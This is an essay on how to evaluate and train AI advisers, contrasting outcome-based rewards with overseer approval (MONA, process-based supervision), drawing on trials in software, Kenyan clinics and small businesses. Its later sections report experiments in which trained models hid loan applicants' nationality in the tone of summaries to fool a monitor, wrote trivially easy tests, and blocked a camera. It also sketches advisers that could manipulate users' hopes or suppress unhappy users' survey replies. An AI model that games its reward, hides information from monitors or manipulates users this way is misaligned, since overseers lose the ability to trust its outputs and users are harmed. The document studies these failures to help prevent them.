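Sixteen people can be enough for such a trial because each developer works both with and without AI, which removes much of the variation between people. The 95% interval for the slowdown was still wide, from 2% to 39%. The method also needs decisions that recur, so it wouldn't work for a nurse deciding once whether to resign.

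The slowdown itself is out of date. METR, which ran the first trial, began a new one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for developers from the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). The true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

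Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. The overall saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the trial will measure no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation. The estimated speedup was 6% overall and 12% for tasks on which developers had expected a substantial benefit. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, even if they exaggerate the benefit.

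A gap between belief and reality may remain now that the tools help. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, the median technical worker reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR doubts that the gains are that large, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier result. But the survey covered newer tools and different people from the trial, so the difference between their results wouldn't measure the gap.

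### Better notes and uncertain benefits for patients

Medical trials can follow what happens to patients when their clinicians receive the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a consultation and suggest changes to the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to test patients' outcomes and not only clinicians' performance.

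Experts who reviewed 2,000 records judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans to be better with the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients were equally satisfied with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the comparison because the two groups weren't spread evenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other.

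These results rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 11,000 patients per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more after accounting for similarities among patients who see the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues cite a requirement of more than 100,000 patients for rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

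Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and disregarded the rest. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so following the advice more often might have helped more patients.

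WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with leading her to an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She may well be right. A few such cases among thousands of patients could matter enormously to the families but hardly change the average outcome. A missed heart defect also might not count as a treatment failure within two weeks.

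The tool also reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, while running the language model cost about 4 cents. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network found that a nearly identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. This is strong evidence of diagnostic ability. But because the cases were simulated, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the study couldn't measure whether clinicians would follow the system's advice or whether patients would recover.

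Simulations of financial advice have a similar gap. Stanford's business school describes research in which most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings with AI advice, and many retired with more than $1 million. But about 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. Good advice may explain part of the difference, but a trial with real savers would be needed to show how many follow it.

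### Who gains and who loses

An average effect near zero can also hide a benefit for some people and a loss for others. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya. They gave some owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide, so that both groups would feel they had received help. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys.

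| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |

The gain for stronger businesses corresponds to about 15% more revenue or profit, and the loss for weaker ones to nearly 10% less. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, along with comparisons by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT. The difference between stronger and weaker businesses had a p-value of 0.013, below the stricter threshold of 0.017 appropriate for three tests. The difference is therefore more credible than one noticed afterwards, though the gain for stronger businesses is uncertain by itself.

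The reason for the difference is less clear. The 2024 draft suggested that weaker businesses had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which advice the owners chose to carry out. If the published explanation is right, a developer would not find the problem by checking only the adviser's answers.

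It also matters who benefits from the outcome a trial measures. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports large randomised experiments in which generative AI increased sales on an online retail platform. This benefited the sellers. Shoppers may have benefited too, if they found better products, but the extra sales could also include overpriced ones.

Looking at subgroups can make rare harm much easier to detect. Suppose again that an adviser harms 2% of users by one standard deviation. If researchers could identify those users before the trial, they would need only 16 of them per group. A group of about 800 users would include that many, compared with the 40,000 needed otherwise. Usually researchers will have only a rough indicator, such as low savings or a recent bereavement. If the indicator covers 10% of users and includes everyone at risk, the average harm among those users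 is 0.2 standard deviations. The trial then needs 400 of them per group, which requires groups of 4,000 users.

Searching through many subgroups for a significant result undoes much of this advantage. With 20 independent subgroups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25% reduces that chance to about 5%, but roughly doubles the number of people required. If two subgroups each make up half the sample, detecting a difference between their effects takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

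Researchers testing an adviser for nurses could choose one or two likely risk factors in advance, such as having less than three months' savings, and recruit extra nurses who have them. If an unexpected group seems to do badly, the researchers can recruit more nurses from that group for a second trial before concluding that the adviser harms them.

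## Training on outcomes and training on approval

A developer who has followed users for a year could use the results to train the adviser as well as to evaluate it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. **Value.** What matters about advice is what happens to people because of it.
2. **Measurement.** Developers can measure what happens.
3. **Credit.** They can work out how much of it is due to the advice.
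4. **Incentives.** Rewarding good outcomes encourages nothing worse than rewarding good ratings does.

If all four premises are true, a developer who can afford outcome data has little reason to train on ratings. The premise about value follows almost directly from the definition of real impact, although that definition leaves out a right to autonomy. Whether the other three hold depends on the kind of decision. They are plausible for a shopping adviser, because a shop knows within weeks whether a customer has returned a laptop, but much less plausible for the nurse.

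### Delay, missing answers and luck

The nurse's outcome won't be known for a year, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model that advised her. Denton and colleagues point out that the established ways of following people over time, such as repeated diaries and panel studies, are hard to scale up. The evidence also tends to arrive after developers have settled a model's objectives and training data.

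Some outcomes are never collected. The patients she leaves behind at the hospital, for example, didn't use the assistant and haven't agreed to answer questions about it. Even among users, collecting outcomes at scale could lead to surveillance, an objection that Anderson and colleagues take seriously. They recommend collecting as little as possible, and only from people who opt in. This protects privacy but makes the data less representative, because volunteers may differ from everyone else.

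Developers who can't measure the outcome they want may settle for one that is easier to record. Denton and colleagues describe this in recommender systems. Researchers and platforms recognised that clicks and likes were a poor guide to users' longer-term interests, so they began to optimise for "long-term value". But they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product. The new measure covered a longer period but didn't track well-being much better.

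Luck makes it harder to credit an outcome to the advice. Suppose good advice gives a nurse a 60% chance of being content in a year, and poor advice gives her a 50% chance. If we compare one nurse who received good advice with one who received poor advice, their outcomes will be the same half the time. The nurse with good advice will do better 30% of the time, and the nurse with poor advice will do better 20% of the time. So when their outcomes differ, the nurse with poor advice will have done better in two cases out of five.

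*Process Orientation*, an essay about work, recommends avoiding this problem by judging a decision by what the person knew at the time and ignoring how it turned out. A developer can also average outcomes over many users. By the formula for trial sizes, telling these two kinds of advice apart takes about 400 nurses for each. That is feasible for a question that thousands of people ask, but not for an unusual one.

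Reinforcement learning has one advantage here, which is that the model samples its answers at random, so two nurses in the same position can receive different advice by chance, as in a randomised trial. The drawback is that some people act on worse advice so that the model can learn from the result.

A developer also has to work out which part of a long conversation affected the outcome. Anderson and colleagues warn that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the period gets longer, and that training then tends to follow whatever frequent signal is available. A technique called potential-based shaping can add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour scores best overall, but they point out that it doesn't help developers decide what the final reward should be.

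### What a reward for outcomes encourages

The premise about incentives is the most doubtful. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure over short periods with goals that aren't. For example, trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't show what would help him work out whether he should. It also contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life.

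Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between such goals, because it can search through many strategies for raising a measurement. In one of his examples, investors who want to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have done so. People can correct these problems for a while by improving the proxies, but he expects the task to become too complex for human reasoning.

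Christiano's forecast is about whole societies, and he supports it with argument rather than experiments. Its concern still applies to outcome training, because a survey a year later is also a measurement, and an adviser could raise its score in at least three ways without giving better advice.

An adviser rewarded for users' later satisfaction could steer what they want. Suppose the nurse hopes for a specialist post and has a 30% chance of getting it. She would rate her year 10 out of 10 if she succeeded and 4 if she failed, for an average of 5.8. If the adviser gradually persuaded her that she had never wanted the post, she would rate the year 7. It is debatable whether lowering her hopes would harm her, but the reward would encourage it either way.

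It could also favour users who were likely to do well anyway. Suppose 100 nurses have savings and 100 are in debt. Advice would raise the number who do well from 80 to 85 among those with savings, and from 20 to 40 among those in debt.

| Who receives advice | Share of advised nurses who do well | Additional nurses who do well because of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62.5% | 25 |
| Only nurses with savings | 85% | 5 |

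If a developer counts only people who finish the conversation, an assistant can raise its score by giving people in debt such discouraging replies that they leave. Counting everyone who asked, and measuring the total gain over a comparison group, would remove this incentive.

Finally, the adviser could affect which outcomes the developer records. Suppose 60% of users do well, and 50% of them answer the follow-up survey, compared with 20% of those who do badly. The recorded success rate is then 79%. Under a new version, only 55% do well, but the adviser leads users who do badly to blame themselves, so only 10% of them answer. The recorded success rate rises to 86%.

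Ratings have similar faults, so the choice between them and outcomes depends on which gives an adviser more scope to raise its score without helping. When an outside party records a definite result, such as a returned laptop, the adviser can do little to influence the record, so outcome training is probably better than ratings, as the purchases in the hindsight experiments suggest. When the result is the nurse's own opinion after a year of conversations, outcome training rewards forms of long-term influence that ratings of single answers mostly don't.

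### Approval before the outcome

The opposite approach rewards a step because an overseer expects it to help, before anyone sees the result. In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they predict an overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Such an agent has no goal of its own for the nurse's future, so it has no reason to manipulate events to achieve one.

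Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, proposed a related approach called process-based supervision. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* quotes their description of systems built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". In the nurse's case, the system might establish what she wants, read the clinic's accounts, compare the hours, and ask what she would live on if the clinic closed. An overseer would assess each step, so the developer wouldn't need to find out what happened to her.

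An annotator who compares two answers is already giving a basic form of approval in advance. A better overseer would have more time, relevant expertise and access to the accounts. But a better overseer doesn't change the incentives of a system that takes many steps, because ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards early steps for their effect on later scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the two methods choose the action that maximises:

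ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. A system trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful. This training is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. An adviser would do this if it lowered the nurse's hopes in March and received a good satisfaction score in December.

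### A loan adviser that hid nationality

One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments involves a decision-support task. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed made-up loan applications in two steps:

1. It rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality. A second model monitored the text and penalised any mention of nationality.
2. It accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text.

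The researchers built a bias into the data. The "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case, but in only 70% of cases matched whether their income exceeded their expenses. The model could therefore get a higher score by using nationality, which it wasn't supposed to do.

They trained the model five times with each method, using the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced scores that should have been impossible without knowing the applicant's nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

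To confirm that nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed the applicant's nationality in other applications and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse on these applications, while the MONA model did about as well as before. The MONA model had scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Its training didn't reward hiding information in the summaries, because the reward for the final decision didn't affect how it learned to write them.

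The experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to pass hidden information between steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid nationality. They suggest that it tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

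In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that poor programs could pass them. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

### How much of the outcome can the overseer see?

MONA's protection depends on approval that isn't based on observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model finish processing each loan application, then using the score of the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, even though its own training was still limited to one step.

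They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approving a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI system continues | Rules out good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May approve a trick that the overseer hasn't noticed |
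| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The step may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulator | Keeps most of the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The AI system finishes the task in reality | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. Greater accuracy isn't always safer. In the prediction market, for example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

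Hindsight simulation belongs in the lower half of the table because a simulated outcome determines the reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it addresses sycophancy, a single-step problem that MONA can't fix. For future systems more capable than people, they consider it safer to give feedback before seeing an outcome and to improve the overseer's ability to judge single steps. Correcting an adviser that flatters the nurse in one reply requires a better-informed judge, while MONA becomes relevant when an adviser can influence her over many conversations.

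### The overseer's mistakes

Training on approval limits steering, but it passes on the overseer's errors. Suppose staying at the hospital is worth 6 to the nurse, and moving is worth 8 if the clinic survives and 2 if it closes. The overseer thinks 10% of such clinics close within a year, but the true figure is 40%.

overseer's estimate of moving = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

true value of moving = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

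The overseer approves of moving, so the adviser recommends it to every nurse in this position, leaving them worse off by 0.4 on average. Approval training would not correct this, however many clinics closed. Outcome training eventually would, provided the nurses whose clinics closed were still answering the developer's questions.

An overseer may also reject good advice because it looks wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins must be good. When an adviser's surprising recommendation raises a satisfaction score, the recommendation might be good, or it might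 exploit a flaw in the score.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* accepts that the approach removes one incentive to seek power in the real world, but raises several objections. Training on approval still teaches a system to impress its auditors. Its explanations could become more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false where the auditors can't check them. The system might also develop long-term aims that nobody rewarded. An auditor who sees only one step may lack the context to judge it without doing almost as much work as the system did. To assess an adviser's twentieth reply to the nurse, for instance, the auditor would have to read the previous nineteen.

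According to the essay, these limits will probably make highly capable systems much less useful than those trained without them. That prediction is about a particular kind of future AI, and the test-writing experiment shows that the limits can make a system more useful when the outcome measure is poor. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the limits to reduce performance somewhat, and in early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They expected the case for it to strengthen as models became more capable, so their advice doesn't automatically apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

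### What the 2026 proposals would have to measure

The optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues proposed in August 2026 could be trained on either outcomes or approval. Their easiest training signal to obtain scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. This is training on approval, since an overseer guided by psychological theory judges each reply before its effects are known. Researchers would have to show that people who receive such replies do better later.

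Training on the most expensive signal, which compares whole conversations by users' later regret, is outcome training. An adviser could reduce regret by helping people choose well, or by convincing them that they never had a better option. To distinguish the two, developers would need evidence about the options as well as the user's feelings. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, to evaluate the mode in studies. This is safer than using the answers as a reward, because the adviser isn't directly trained to improve them.

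They want limits on harm to other people too, so someone would have to measure the effects on the sister in a family quarrel. They answer critics who call outcome data too noisy and intrusive by arguing that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it doesn't show that developers should train on them.

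Denton and colleagues' November 2026 paper on alignment myopia sets out a research agenda but doesn't specify a reward. The agenda covers thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. Developers would have to find out, for example, how well people work without the assistant, whether they can still cope with disagreement, and whether they trust their own judgment. Denton and colleagues also ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Any outcome reward involves these choices, even if nobody writes them down.

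In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI asks models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America quotes the company describing the central value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The Spec's account of minimising harm concerns the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, although the central value sounds like a goal about outcomes. A model that checked the clinic's accounts carefully and recommended the job could meet the harm standard even if the clinic later closed for unforeseeable reasons.

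To test whether a model meets the Spec, OpenAI would have to measure whether the model correctly infers what a person values and gives reasonable advice for pursuing it. The Spec's new guidance on context covers how past conversations and memories should inform that inference. Interviewing the nurse separately would be a better check than asking the model to grade its own inferences about her. Evaluators would also need to test for steering, because memories that improve those inferences could also make the model better at influencing her.

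There is little evidence yet about how well this works. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers. Such examples teach a model little about difficult cases like the nurse's choice between salary and sleep.

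### Approving in advance and auditing afterwards

Developers can combine the two kinds of signal in several ways:

| Design | Incentive to steer users | Effect on the overseer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Train on approval only | Limited mainly to what impresses the overseer | They persist |
| Train on approval and audit by outcome | Adds weak pressure if developers choose versions by their audits | Audits can reveal them |
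| Train on outcomes over a short period and on approval beyond it | Grows with the length of the period | Short-term mistakes become less important |
| Let overseers approve several options, then choose the one with the best predicted outcome | Limited to the approved options | Good options that they rejected stay excluded |
| Train on outcomes and penalise abuses that a monitor detects | Strong, and includes evading the monitor | Recorded outcomes can correct them |

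Farquhar and colleagues tested the trade-off in the third row in a simple simulation. A program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Programs trained to look only one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. Those trained to look further ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two. When the researchers added noise to the approval, programs had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but within a certain range of steps they still did it without cheating. A developer would have to find the equivalent range for an AI adviser by experiment, and a mistake could affect real users.

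For slow and personal decisions, training on approval and auditing by outcome seems the best of these designs. Developers learn what happens to people, but the adviser isn't rewarded for influencing their reports, because no individual report affects the reward for a conversation. Suppose overseers think that 10% of small clinics close within a year, and the developer follows up 100 nurses who moved to one. If the true rate is 40%, the developer will find about 40 closures instead of the expected 10. The developer can then give the overseers the correct rate, and they can stop approving the advice.

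Smaller mistakes take longer to find. If the true rate were 13%, the developer would need to follow about 840 nurses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An audit also can't reveal mistakes about effects it doesn't record, such as those on patients at the nurse's old hospital.

As with a gold measure, releasing whichever version does best in the audit turns the audit into a target, which could favour advisers that discourage unhappy users from replying. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on every outcome, but it can build up over many releases. The developer can reduce it by drawing a new random sample each time, including people who stopped using the assistant, and having an outside group run the survey. Where possible, the audit should also use records that the adviser can't influence. For example, a business register can show whether the clinic is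 still open without relying on what the nurse believes.
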